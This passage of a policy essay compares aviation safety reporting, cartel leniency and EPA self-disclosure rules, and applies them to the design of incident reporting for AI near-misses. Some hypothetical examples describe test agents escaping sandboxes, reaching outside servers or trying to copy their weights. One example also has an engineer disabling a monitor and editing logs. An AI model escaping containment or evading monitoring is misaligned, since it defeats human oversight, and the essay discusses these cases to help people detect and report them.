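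When an employee's report reveals to the FAA member of the committee that the airline itself broke a rule, the FAA can still accept a voluntary disclosure from the airline. Without this exception, the employer could lose its protection whenever an employee reported such a violation, and managers would have a reason to discourage reporting.

| | ASRS | Voluntary disclosure | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|
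| Who reports | Anyone in aviation | The company | An employee |
| Who receives the report | NASA | The FAA | A committee of company, employees and FAA |
| Deadline | 10 days, for the waiver | Normally 24 hours after discovery | Up to the committee; none for sole-source reports |
| If the FAA already knows | Waiver still available | Usually no protection | Committee may consider how promptly the employee reported |
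| What the reporter still faces | A finding of violation on record | The cost of the fix and audit | Corrective action, such as retraining |

### Error, at-risk behavior and recklessness

Just culture is a more general account of which conduct deserves protection. The psychologist James Reason, in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), described it as an atmosphere of trust in which people feel encouraged to report safety problems but know which behavior is unacceptable. He rejected a blanket amnesty because he thought workers would find it unjust to leave outrageous conduct unpunished.

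David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who helped bring just culture into American health care, distinguishes three kinds of behavior. Human error is an unintended action, such as entering a wrong number. Managers should console the person and change whatever made the mistake easy. At-risk behavior is a choice whose danger the person does not see or wrongly thinks is justified, such as skipping a check that has never caught anything. Managers should coach the person and remove the incentives for the shortcut. Recklessness is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and Marx reserves punishment for it. He judges people by their choices, regardless of the outcome.

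Reason also popularized the psychologist Neil Johnston's substitution test. A reviewer imagines the person involved replaced by someone with similar training and experience, in the same circumstances and with the same information. If the substitute would probably have acted the same way, blaming the person involved is inappropriate, and the working conditions are more likely to be the cause.

An AI engineer might set up a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing an agent, and accidentally leave it connected to the internet. A reviewer could ask colleagues to configure the same sandbox from the same instructions. If several of them leave the connection open, the engineer passes the test, and the developer should change the default setting. If none of them does, the engineer may need training, but the act is still an error. If the engineer instead knowingly skipped a final connection check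 because the whole team skips it, that is at-risk behavior, and coaching one engineer will achieve little unless the team changes its habits.

A second engineer chooses to switch off monitoring to meet a deadline, so this cannot be simple error. If the monitor had raised false alarms for weeks, colleagues often disabled it, and the engineer believed another control covered the same risk, this is at-risk behavior. Applying the substitution test would then shift attention to the managers who set the deadline and tolerated the practice. If the engineer knew the agent had tried to escape the day before and nothing else was monitoring it, the act was reckless. If the engineer edited the logs afterwards, that would be concealment, and the engineer would lose protection whatever the original act was.

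The ASRS waiver would treat the second engineer more harshly than just culture does, because its first condition excludes every deliberate violation, even a well-meant shortcut. Unlike Marx, the waiver also takes the outcome into account. The United and TWA crews made the same mistake, but under today's rules only the United crew could seek a waiver, because the TWA flight ended in an accident. Excluding accidents is defensible, since an investigation has to establish why people died, but it has little to do with how blameworthy the pilots were.

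### Who draws the line

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, argues in *Just Culture* (2007) that these categories matter less than who applies them. The evidence alone doesn't settle whether an act was an honest mistake or reckless. Somebody has to decide, usually after learning how the event ended, and often with an interest in the answer. A manager who set an impossible deadline, for example, has a reason to call the engineer reckless. If employees distrust the person who will judge them, they will stop reporting, however carefully the policy defines its terms.

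The sandbox examples support his view. Small changes in what the engineer knew put the same act in a different category, and people rely on memory and incomplete logs to reconstruct what someone knew.

Defenders of just culture can answer that refusing to draw a line leaves prosecutors and employers to draw their own. Dekker accepts that somebody must decide, and he wants organizations to settle in advance who that will be and to involve people who know the work. An ASAP committee partly does this, because the employees' representative takes part in the decision and management cannot classify an act as reckless on its own. The FAA member still has the final word in a dispute over a violation, but the employee at least knows beforehand who will be on the committee.

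Near-misses should also be easier to judge fairly than accidents. Reviewers who know that people died tend to see the danger as obvious in retrospect. After a near-miss, they have less reason to look for someone to punish, although they may excuse a reckless act because it did no damage.

### What fifty years of reports show

People do use the system. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the total at over 2.3 million reports, with monthly intake now generally above 10,000. NASA has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts based on them. It says that the reports contributed to several lasting changes:

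- Crew resource management, which trains crews to share work and speak up about problems
- The 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical phases of flight
- The system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision
- The replacement of the title "pilot not flying" with "pilot monitoring", which better describes the job

NASA is assessing its own program here, and crash investigations also helped bring about some of these changes. Nobody can say how many accidents the reports prevented. Reynard acknowledges that it is impossible to document a non-event, though he thinks it reasonable to assert that ASRS has saved lives. The evidence is stronger for the more modest claim that protected reports almost immediately gave people with the power to fix hazards something to act on. In its first quarter the system received 1,464 reports and produced 130 alerts,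 and *NASA aviation safety reporting system* records that the FAA and others responded to 108 of the alerts.

The number of reports is a poor measure of how dangerous flying is. ASRS had received about 558,000 reports by roughly 2002 and has received more than three times as many since. Over the past 20 years, according to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, accidents have trended downward even though people fly more hours. Much of the growth in reports must come from greater awareness and trust, and from easier filing. The FAA warns that ASRS data should not generally be used to determine trends, because the reports are unverified and cover only some of the events that occur. Some pilots may file mainly to reduce their own culpability, so the waiver affects which events appear in the database.

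A falling count is just as ambiguous. In the first half of 2025, reports to the foundation's ASAP program fell from 210 in January to 146 in June, while regulatory violations fell from six to none. AIN (2025) lists seasonal effects and improved safety among the possible reasons, but considers it more likely that employees were reporting less, since other programs still received plenty of reports. At the end of the year the foundation called the decline encouraging and said it would watch for "reporting fatigue". An AI regulator that ranked developers by how many near-misses they reported would have the same difficulty and would also punish the most candid developer.

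### When the reporter is a company

A pilot who reports a near-miss was usually on the aircraft and could have died. Such a pilot already wants the hazard fixed, so removing the fear of punishment may be enough to get a report. An AI developer profits from moving quickly, while outsiders bear much of the harm if a control fails. Waiving the developer's penalty makes reporting less risky but doesn't give it the pilot's personal stake in fixing the hazard. The contrast isn't absolute, since mechanics, dispatchers and controllers, who work on the ground, filed 759 of the 8,846 reports that ASRS received in February 2026.

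The tests for individuals also work badly for companies. A pilot can misread an altitude inadvertently, but a developer's decision to rely on one filter instead of two is usually deliberate, made through budgets and meetings. The substitution test is particularly weak because, if every developer is racing to release a model, a typical competitor might have taken the same shortcut, and the test would excuse them all. A regulator needs a fixed safety standard to compare the company with. The five-year rule would be too strict, since a developer running huge numbers of agents would seldom go that long without a violation. The FAA's approach to companies, which considers repeat violations case by case, would be more workable.

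Anonymity would also be harder for AI reports. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but there are only a few frontier developers, so a report detailed enough to be useful would often reveal whose model it described.

Voluntary disclosure by airlines is therefore a closer precedent than the pilot's waiver, but it depends on inspection. The FAA assigns inspectors to each airline, so an airline that hides a violation runs a real risk of being caught. If a government waived fines for AI developers without inspecting them, the developers could still be better off staying silent.

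Protecting employees could partly make up for a lack of inspectors. If engineers could report near-misses to a committee that included a regulator, their employer would have to assume that one of them might do so, and would have more reason to disclose the event first. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, point out that unions help run ASAP but barely exist in the AI industry. The FAA's rules allow another employee representative to take the union's seat, but one who depends on the company for a job may find it hard to contradict a manager.

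Wei and Heim also doubt that AI developers would join a voluntary system, because developers have been reluctant to share technical information with competitors. Low participation by railroads in a similar system lends some support to this doubt. NASA runs a confidential near-miss system for railroads that closely follows ASRS, but only 23 of about 800 US railroads took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought it was ineffective.

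## Cartels: immunity for the first firm to confess

A cartel is a group of competing companies that secretly agree to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. Its members break the law on purpose and try to leave no evidence, and competition authorities have no equivalent of the inspectors the FAA assigns to airlines. Since 1978, authorities have instead offered leniency to members that confess and cooperate. The first to confess gets the most relief, so each member has to worry that another will confess before it does.

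### The American policy

Under the original policy, a company that disclosed its cartel before anyone else, and before an investigation began, might escape prosecution. Prosecutors could still refuse. In August 1993 they gave up that discretion, according to the US Department of Justice's *Antitrust Chief Announces Two Policy Changes* (1993). The US Department of Justice's *Corporate Leniency Policy* promised not to charge a company that met six conditions:

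- The department's Antitrust Division had not heard about the cartel from any other source.
- The company acted promptly to end its part once it discovered the activity.
- It reported candidly and completely, and cooperated throughout the investigation.
- The confession came from the company itself, not just from individual executives.
- The company compensated injured parties where possible.
- It had not coerced anyone into joining and clearly was not the leader or originator.

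This is transactional immunity from criminal charges, whatever evidence the other members supply later, but customers can still sue.

The 1993 policy also made leniency possible after an investigation had begun. The first company to qualify could escape charges if the Division did not yet have enough evidence to convict it and leniency would not be unfair to the other cartel members. The fairness test became harder to pass as the Division got closer to a case.

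If a company qualified before an investigation began, its directors, officers and staff also escaped charges, provided they admitted their part and cooperated. Without this protection they could go to prison, so the executives who knew most about a cartel would have had good reason to oppose reporting it. If an investigation has already begun, the Division decides whether to protect staff. Hammond and Barnett (2008) note in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the Antitrust Division's Leniency Program* that individuals have also had their own leniency policy since 1994. A manager who thinks the company will stay silent can therefore go to the Division alone.

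A company that discovers a cartel needs time to investigate, and a rival might confess in the meantime, so the Division issues markers that hold a company's place in line. According to the US Department of Justice's *Criminal Enforcement*, an applicant must provide its name, the product or industry, and the general nature of a violation for which it has found some evidence. While the applicant holds the marker, nobody else can get one for the same conspiracy.

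Applications rose from one a year under the old policy to about one a month in the first year after the 1993 changes, according to the Division's own reports, cited in *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution* (Motta and Polo, 2003). By 1999 there were about two a month. Because the changes took effect together, the figures cannot show how much each one contributed.

The next revision came only in 2022 (Price and Burnham, 2022, *Antitrust Division Updates Enhancing Accessibility*). Applicants must now report promptly after discovering a violation and use their best efforts to repair the harm and improve their compliance programs.

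### The European sliding scale

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, can fine companies but cannot imprison anyone. Its first leniency rules, the *Commission Notice on the non-imposition or reduction of fines in cartel cases* (1996), offered to reduce the fine by 75% to 100% for the first company that came forward before an investigation began. If the first company came forward only after an inspection had failed to produce enough evidence, it could get a reduction of 50% to 75%. Other cooperating companies could get 10% to 50%. The Commission set the reduction only in its final decision, so a company had to confess without knowing what it would pay. That decision also named the company and described its role in the cartel.

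The current rules date from 2006 and are more predictable. According to the European Commission's *Leniency*, the first company to provide enough information to start an investigation pays no fine. Later companies can still get reductions if they supply evidence of "significant added value": 30% to 50% for the first to do so, 20% to 30% for the second and up to 20% for the rest. The 2006 notice also introduced markers, as Mondaq's *European Commission Adopts New Leniency Framework* explains.

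### Why silence is unstable

Suppose firms A and B have been fixing prices, and each would pay a $100 million fine if convicted. There is a one-in-three chance that the authority investigates them. If it does, it has a 60% chance of proving the case without a confession, so the overall chance of conviction is 20%. The first firm to confess pays nothing. If both confess, each is equally likely to be first.

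| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | Each expects to lose $20m | A loses $100m, B loses nothing |
| **A confesses** | A loses nothing, B loses $100m | Each expects to lose $50m |

Confessing saves A $20 million if B stays silent and an average of $50 million if B also confesses. A should therefore confess in either case, and so should B, although both would lose less if both stayed silent. Without leniency, a firm that confessed would convict itself, so neither would confess.

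Giving immunity only to the first confessor also preserves most of the punishment. If both firms could confess and pay nothing, the authority would learn about the cartel but collect no fines. Under the first-only rule, the two firms together still pay $100 million.

The table leaves out the profits that a firm gives up when its confession ends the cartel. Suppose that by staying silent, both firms could expect to earn another $30 million each. Mutual silence is now worth $10 million to each of them, which is better than confessing and getting nothing. A's best choice then depends on how far it trusts B. If *q* is the chance that B confesses, A should confess when

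−50*q* > 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q*,

which is true when *q* is above one in six, or about 17%.

Once an investigation opens, a firm is again better off confessing, whether or not it expects the other to confess. The chance of conviction rises from 20% to 60%, and mutual silence costs each firm $30 million on average, even if the expected profits stay the same. Motta and Polo reach a stronger result in their model, where leniency available only before an investigation has no effect because nothing has changed since the firms decided that collusion was worth the risk. They acknowledge that this result depends on the model's simplicity, since a real firm may get new managers or its potential fine may grow.

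Distrust between firms can also work without any investigators. In *Trust and Deterrence*, a laboratory experiment by Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, leniency combined with high fines strongly deterred cartels even when the authority had no chance of finding one by itself. The result is similar in the payoff example. If the authority can't convict anyone without a confession, A confesses only if it thinks B's chance of confessing is above 38%. Tripling the fine to $300 million lowers that threshold to 17%.

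### When leniency makes cartels cheaper

Leniency also reduces the expected cost of joining a cartel. Motta and Polo study firms that plan to fix prices, confess whenever the authority investigates, and start again once the case is over. In their main model, every firm that confesses pays a reduced fine *R*. Let *a* be the chance of an investigation in each period. A firm earns *M* per period in the cartel and *N* under normal competition, and it can earn *D* once by undercutting its partners. It values each dollar of next period's profit at *d* dollars today. The plan pays when

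*a* < [*M* − (1 − *d*)*D* − *dN*] ÷ (*M* − *N* + *R*).

A smaller *R* makes the right-hand side larger, so the plan remains worthwhile under more frequent investigations. With profits of 10 in the cartel, 2 under competition and 18 from undercutting, and *d* at 0.8, the plan is worthwhile only when the chance of investigation is below 10% if confessors pay the full fine of 40. If they pay nothing, that limit rises to 60%.

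Firms could also plan never to confess. If the authority can prove 75% of its cases without help, that strategy works in the model only when the investigation rate is below 30%. At a rate of 40%, full fines would therefore prevent the cartel, but letting firms confess without a fine would bring it back.

Motta and Polo conclude that an authority that can prevent cartels with full fines should not offer leniency. If it has fewer resources, it should waive the whole fine for firms that confess, because confessions end some cartels and free staff to investigate others. If it has too few resources to convict firms that stay silent, leniency stops working because no firm has a reason to confess. In their model, unlike in the payoff table, every firm that confesses gets relief. They report that an earlier version with relief for only the first firm gave similar results, although limiting relief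 in this way did more harm than good.

The economist Giancarlo Spagnolo has proposed also paying the first firm to confess. He showed that a reward equal to the fines on all the other members can, in theory, deter cartels completely. In the example, A would collect B's $100 million fine by confessing alone, far more than the $10 million it expects if both stay silent. If both confessed, each would be as likely to gain $100 million as to lose it, which is still better than staying silent while the other confesses. Each firm would therefore expect the other to confess, so neither would gain by forming the cartel.

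Motta and Polo think that paying companies that have colluded is generally politically unfeasible. Paying individuals is easier to defend, and Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* discusses proposals to reward managers who bring hard evidence of an undetected cartel. The US now has such a program. According to the Anti-Corruption Report's *How to Adjust Internal Reporting for the DOJ Antitrust Whistleblower Era*, a tip must lead to at least $1 million in monetary sanctions to qualify for a reward, and even employees who took part can qualify unless they coerced others or clearly led or started the scheme.

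### Whether there are fewer cartels

A rise in confessions could mean that leniency is exposing cartels or that it is encouraging firms to form them. Nobody can count undetected cartels, so researchers look for indirect signs.

*Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller 2009) examined every criminal cartel case that the US government filed over 20 years. If a policy both exposes and deters cartels, discoveries should jump soon after it begins and later fall below their original level, because fewer cartels remain to be found. Miller found this pattern around the 1993 revision of the leniency policy. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the policy worked, because discoveries would also have fallen if the Antitrust Division had moved staff from its own investigations to handling confessions.

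The EU's 1996 program looks less successful. *An empirical study of the European corporate leniency program* (Brenner, 2009) examined cases from 1990 to 2003 and found that investigation and prosecution became about one and a half years faster. But the number of cartels detected did not immediately rise. Their average duration did not rise either, though it would be expected to if leniency had broken up stable cartels that had previously escaped notice. *An Empirical Assessment of the European Leniency Notice* (Stephan, 2009) found that the 1996 rules mostly rewarded members of cartels that were failing or had already failed. Most of the leniency cases also followed or roughly coincided with equivalent American investigations.

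The contrast between the two programs suggests that certainty matters, since the US promised immunity in advance and the EU did not until 2002. But executives of American companies also faced prison, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of certainty. Zhou (2016), in *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement*, found that after the EU promised full immunity to the first company to qualify, companies became more likely to apply before an investigation. Zhou also found that investigating one market led to more applications in other markets where one of the same companies was colluding. Borrell and coauthors compared the EU with Spain, which introduced leniency at a different time, and found that leniency destabilized existing cartels at first and deterred new ones in the long run.

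Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of hidden cartels, because researchers can see every cartel that forms. Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008), in *Laboratory evidence on the effectiveness of corporate leniency programs*, had 52 groups of three students play at least 20 rounds of a pricing game for money. The player or players with the lowest price won each round's sales. In some versions the players could discuss prices first, but only if all three agreed. In others, discussion carried a 15% chance per round of detection and a fine of 10% of revenue. Under leniency, the first player to report paid no fine and the second paid half.

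| Rules | Rounds with a cartel | Rounds with prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion allowed, no fines | 47% | 60% |
| Fines | 27% | 50% |
| Fines and leniency | 13% | 16% |

Players voted to discuss prices about as often under fines alone as under fines with leniency. Leniency reduced the number of cartels because one member of the group more often refused to go along with the other two.

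A similar experiment with pairs of players had less encouraging results. In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008) found that leniency reduced the number of cartels but made the remaining ones more stable, so average prices were no lower than without any antitrust law. When the first player to report received a reward, prices fell to the competitive level, although some players still formed cartels, mainly to report their partner and collect the money. Students in short games are a poor substitute for executives who have met for years, but both experiments support the narrower claim that leniency makes people less willing to start a cartel.

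### Lawsuits and the fall in applications

Applications declined in many countries from about 2015. In the US, according to JD Supra, the 2022 revision came after several years in which both fines and the number of companies coming forward fell.

Many lawyers blame private lawsuits. Leniency removes the government's penalty, but customers learn from the confession that they were overcharged. In the US, successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and each cartel member can be liable for the harm caused by the whole cartel.

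To see the effect in the payoff example, suppose that after any confession or conviction, customers sue both firms and each pays $60 million. The last column shows how likely B must be to confess before A should confess too.

| Situation | Fine | Cost of lawsuits to the first confessor | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lawsuits | $100m | None | 17% |
| Lawsuits | $100m | $60m | 54% |
| Lawsuits, with a lower fine | $50m | $60m | 73% |
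| Lawsuits, with reduced damages for the first confessor | $100m | $20m | 20% |

Lawsuits make A much more willing to trust B to stay silent, because confessing then guarantees that A will owe large damages. Lower fines also weaken A's incentive to confess, since immunity saves it less money.

Congress had tried to limit this cost in the Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act of 2004 (ACPERA). A leniency applicant that cooperates satisfactorily with the plaintiffs pays only the actual damage from its own sales, while the other members remain liable for triple damages on all the cartel's sales. The last row shows why this should help, but an applicant can't be certain beforehand that a court will find its cooperation satisfactory. Competition Policy International's *25 Years of Leniency* (2019) included an article by John Taladay on why ACPERA "isn't working" and how to fix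 it.

The EU's 2014 directive on damages claims made it easier for victims to sue, while protecting companies that confess. National courts may not order anyone to disclose a leniency statement to plaintiffs, but they can order disclosure of emails and other documents that existed before the investigation. A company with full immunity is also generally liable only to its own direct and indirect customers and suppliers, unless the other victims cannot get full compensation from the rest of the cartel.

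Lawsuits are unlikely to be the whole explanation. American plaintiffs could claim triple damages throughout the 1990s, when applications were rising, so lawsuits explain the later American decline only together with something else, such as lower fines. They explain the European decline better, because suits became easier there at about the time applications fell. Companies may also be discouraged by having to apply to several authorities at once and by the risk that those authorities will share their statements. Finally, leniency may have deterred enough cartels that fewer remain to confess.

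### Who else knows about an AI near-miss

A developer that alone knows about a near-miss has no partner who might report it first. It weighs what it would lose by reporting against the ordinary risk of discovery, and limiting immunity to the first to report would not change that comparison. Leniency could still help by reducing the penalty, and Motta and Polo's objection to offering it only before an investigation applies less here. Cartel members know from the start what they are hiding, whereas a developer learns of a near-miss after it happens and then has a new decision to make.

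But near-misses often involve other organizations. An outside evaluator may have run the test, a cloud company may have hosted the agent, and a third company may have noticed the agent trying to get into its systems. Any of them could report the event. In the example from the first section, the developer faced a 20% chance of discovery and would report without any waiver once that chance passed 30%. If three other organizations each had an independent 10% chance of reporting, the overall chance of exposure would rise to about 42%.

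The cases from 2026 show that shared knowledge is not enough to ensure disclosure. Irregular ran the evaluation behind the Gemini breaches, yet the public learned of them from a newspaper. An evaluator depends on developers for work and has often signed a confidentiality agreement. The 10% chances in the example are not really independent, since the same contract terms or commercial pressure could keep all three organizations quiet.

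Cartel leniency works because every member is guilty and can escape punishment by confessing. An evaluator or cloud company that has broken no rule gains nothing from immunity. A legislature could make immunity valuable to it by requiring every organization that learns of a near-miss to report it, and giving full relief to the first that does. The legislature could also pay for reports, as Spagnolo suggests for cartels. But an evaluator that earned money from each near-miss would have a reason to provoke them, much as some of the students formed cartels to report them.

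A strict first-only rule could also delay warnings, because a developer might not alert the affected company until it had filed its own report, for fear that the company would file first. The rule could also discourage later reports, and regulators need several accounts of the same event because the developer has the agent's reasoning traces while the host has the network logs. The EU's sliding scale would be a better model than the American rule, since later reporters could still earn relief by adding useful evidence. Markers would also help, because a developer could reserve its place within hours by naming the model and the kind of event, warn everyone affected, and then spend weeks working out what had happened.

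A developer can also choose who else knows about a near-miss. A cartel's members necessarily know about each other, but a frontier developer can test its models in-house and run them in its own data centers. If outside evaluators became likely to report near-misses, a developer might give them less access, and they would then find fewer. A race to report first would therefore be more reliable where the law already requires outside testing.

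Relief would also have to be generous. Motta and Polo show that confessors need a bigger discount than Kaplow and Shavell's model implies if confessing costs them future profits as well as a fine. A cartel member loses the profits from high prices, while an AI developer would mainly lose sales if a report forced it to delay a model.

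## Environmental and criminal law: penalty relief for companies that disclose

A company that discovers it has broken a pollution rule usually has no accomplice who might confess first. An AI developer that alone knows about a near-miss is therefore more like this company than like a cartel member.

A company must decide whether to look for breaches before it has anything to report. Kaplow and Shavell assume that offenders know what they have done, but a large company must often pay to find out. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) gives the example of Occidental Petroleum, which had to monitor 140,000 points in Texas for possible leaks. Such a search creates records and witnesses that a prosecutor or plaintiff can use. In several well-known cases, companies told regulators about emissions that they had thought harmless, and the regulators fined them. AI developers have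 a similar reason not to search their old transcripts.

### The nine conditions

In December 1995, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces US federal pollution law, issued a policy of reducing fines for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000) revised the policy's terms, and the revised terms still apply.

EPA's civil penalties combine the economic benefit, which is what the company saved or gained by breaking the rule, with a gravity component, which is an added punitive amount. A company that meets nine conditions pays no gravity component, and one that meets all but the first pays a quarter of it. EPA can still recover the economic benefit, so that violators don't gain an advantage over competitors that complied on time.

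Suppose an AI law bars developers from letting test agents reach the internet and adopts EPA's conditions for penalty relief. On March 3 an agent gets through a misconfigured network relay and connects to a university's server, where it does no damage. An engineer notices on March 10. This is still an incident, because the agent got past a control.

| Condition | What EPA requires | The developer's case |
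|---|---|---|
| 1. Systematic discovery | An audit or compliance management system found the violation | Met if a scheduled log review found it; if the engineer found it by chance, the reduction is 75% |
| 2. Voluntary discovery | No law, permit or settlement required the monitoring that found it | Met only if the developer reviews its logs by choice |
| 3. Prompt disclosure | Written notice within 21 days of discovery, or sooner if another law demands it | Due by March 31, because the clock starts when any employee has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation |
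| 4. Independent discovery | Disclosure before an investigation, a complaint or a whistleblower's report, and before the agency was about to find out | Not met if the university complains to the regulator first |
| 5. Correction | A fix within 60 days in most cases, and a remedy for any harm | The developer must repair the relay by May 9 |
| 6. Prevention | A written agreement to take steps against a recurrence | The developer could block outside connections by default |
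| 7. No repeat violations | No closely related violation at the same facility within three years, or as part of a pattern across facilities within five | Not met if the regulator penalized a similar escape last year |
| 8. No excluded violations | No serious actual harm, no possible "imminent and substantial endangerment", no breach of an order or settlement | The agent did no harm, but the regulator must judge what it might have done |
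| 9. Cooperation | The company supplies the information EPA needs and does not hide or destroy evidence | The developer must preserve the agent's transcripts and hand over what the regulator needs |

Suppose the developer's penalty is $3 million, made up of a $2.5 million gravity component and the $500,000 it saved by not isolating its test network properly. If it meets every condition, it pays $500,000. If the only condition it fails is systematic discovery, because the engineer found the event by chance, it pays $1.125 million. If it fails any other condition, the policy does not reduce the penalty.

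Condition 2 would exclude many AI cases. EPA refuses relief for emissions that a legally required monitor detects. If an AI law required developers to monitor their agents, as a sensible one probably would, any escape caught by that monitoring would be ineligible. A legal duty to report does not make a violation ineligible, because the condition concerns only how the company discovered it.

Condition 8 suits near-misses even less, because they by definition carry a foreseeable or imminent risk. If the agent had been trying to copy its weights, a regulator could call the event an imminent endangerment and refuse relief for the kind of report it most needs. When EPA revised its policy in 2000, it had never refused relief under either harm clause, but a developer's lawyers could not count on an AI regulator to show the same restraint.

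Condition 7 counts an earlier disclosure as a previous violation if it earned a penalty reduction. A developer that reported one escape might therefore get no relief for a similar one two years later, which would discourage the second report.

The policy is also a weaker promise than the FAA's regulation on pilots' reports. It is guidance for settling cases, which EPA may depart from and companies can't enforce in court. EPA will generally not recommend criminal charges against a company that meets conditions 2 to 9, but the Justice Department makes the final decision, and individual employees can still be prosecuted.

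### What companies disclosed

By October 1999, about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. EPA presented this as a success. Pfaff and Sanchirico examined about 3,400 violations that companies had disclosed in 137 cases from 1994 to 1999. They compared these with more than 20,000 violations from EPA's ordinary enforcement over the same years.

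| | Disclosed under the audit policy | Ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Share that were reporting or record-keeping violations | 91.5% | 17% |
| Average fine per violation, before any reduction for disclosure | $5,674 | $17,800 in administrative cases, $527,236 in court cases |

The telephone company GTE alone disclosed 600 violations, 511 of which were failures to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compares all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 violators that did not. It also finds that companies tended to disclose reporting violations rather than emissions or permit violations, which are more serious.

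Pfaff and Sanchirico's main explanation concerns the makeup of the fine. Let *F* be the total fine, *x* the share of it that is punitive, and *p* the chance that EPA finds the violation by itself. A company that discloses and gets the full reduction pays *F*(1 − *x*). One that hides the violation expects to pay *pF*. Disclosure is cheaper when

*x* > 1 − *p*.

Raising the total fine would not bring in more reports if the punitive share stayed the same, because the total cancels out when a company compares disclosing with staying silent. GTE had saved only $52,264 by not filing and faced a gravity component of $2.38 million, so its punitive share was 98%, and a detection risk of just over 2% was enough to make disclosure worthwhile. A factory that had saved a lot by not buying pollution controls might have a punitive share of only 50%, and would disclose only if it thought its chance of being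 caught was above 50%.

In the AI example, the punitive share is 83%, so the developer should disclose if the chance of discovery is above 17%. With only the 75% reduction, that threshold rises to 37.5%. Lawsuits and bad publicity would raise both thresholds.

The formula suggests a serious problem for AI law. A developer that forgets to file a form saves almost nothing, but one that skips a required test and releases its model two months early could earn more than any likely fine. Few developers will confess if the regulator then takes those earnings, but letting them keep the money makes skipping tests profitable.

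Private lawsuits may also have kept serious violations out of the program. Pfaff and Sanchirico explain that plaintiffs generally cannot sue over a reporting failure that a company has corrected and disclosed, but that they have a better case over an illegal discharge that caused harm. Condition 2 probably contributed too, because factories find many emissions violations through monitors that the law requires.

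Companies may also have disclosed minor violations to distract EPA from major ones. Pfaff and Sanchirico discussed this possibility with agency staff but reached no firm conclusion.

### Whether disclosers improved

Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested whether a company's disclosure predicts its later conduct. They studied facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, using inspection records from 1991 to 2003 and reports of one-time toxic releases, such as those from ruptured tanks. If companies kept their promise to audit themselves, they should have had fewer such releases after disclosing.

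On average, facilities that disclosed violations improved their compliance, and regulators inspected them less. But Toffel and Short found strong evidence of both effects only at facilities that already had clean compliance records. Facilities with poor records did not improve and got no significant relief from inspection. In the published version (2011), Toffel and Short conclude that disclosers improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, so the lighter inspection was warranted.

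The policy may not have caused the improvement. A company might start disclosing because it has hired a more careful manager, who would have reduced accidents anyway. But when regulators decide whom to inspect, the cause matters less than whether disclosure predicts good conduct, which it apparently did for companies with clean records.

These results make the distraction theory more plausible in one respect, because a company that disclosed something minor could expect fewer inspections, though EPA never promised this. One inspector told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious of a company that disclosed, and another said he would be more suspicious. But regulators mostly reduced inspections at facilities that went on to have fewer accidents, which suggests that few companies fooled them.

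### Whether minor confessions are worth collecting

Critics object that these schemes can produce many reports while serious violations stay hidden. Reports of minor violations can even do harm if they take up staff time. Pfaff and Sanchirico compare the EPA to a prosecutor who must respond to every confession and so has less time for serious crimes.

The standard reply, from Kaplow and Shavell, is that each confession saves the authority the cost of finding the offender. It is weak here because EPA was hardly looking for most of the violations that companies disclosed. One section of the law, on notifying local authorities about hazardous chemicals, accounted for 58% of the disclosed violations but almost none of the violations found through ordinary enforcement.

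A better reply is that minor breaches can matter. Firefighters, for example, need to know that a building contains sulfuric acid. An audit that finds a missing form may also find a leak, which the company then repairs without telling anyone. Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000) proposes basing fines on how much effort a company puts into investigating itself, and their later article stresses that such a scheme need not require disclosure. That suits pollution better than AI near-misses, because a repaired leak is no longer a problem, but when a developer quietly fixes a weak control, other developers may still have the same weakness.

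In 2015, EPA also made minor reports easier to handle by opening an electronic system that processes routine disclosures automatically. According to National Law Review, more than 10,000 entities have disclosed violations at nearly 28,000 facilities. About 55% of the violations fall under the chemical-reporting statute and 17% under the Clean Air Act, compared with 72% and 0.2% in Pfaff and Sanchirico's data. Companies seem to be disclosing a wider range of violations, although some Clean Air Act violations are also paperwork violations.

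The critics are therefore largely right about the disclosures EPA received under the policy in the 1990s, but Toffel and Short's results suggest that even minor disclosures helped EPA decide where to send inspectors. An AI regulator could discourage disclosures meant to distract it by announcing that disclosing will not affect a developer's chance of inspection, an experiment that Pfaff and Sanchirico suggested for EPA. However, the regulator could then no longer save resources by inspecting reliable developers less.

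More inspection might not bring in more serious reports, although in theory it should. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* reports a more encouraging finding by Short that watching companies works better than warning them once they have promised to police themselves. EPA has recently moved away from aggressive enforcement. Fish and Walkley (2026), in *Client Notice EPA Memorandum*, describe a December 2025 instruction to put compliance first in all civil cases.

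### The dispute over secret audits

Many companies thought EPA's offer too limited, and state legislatures went further. Oregon passed the first audit-privilege law in 1993. By August 2001, according to a list that Pfaff and Sanchirico reproduce, 25 states let companies withhold certain audit documents from courts and opposing parties. Twenty of those states also gave companies some immunity from penalties for violations they disclosed, as did Rhode Island.

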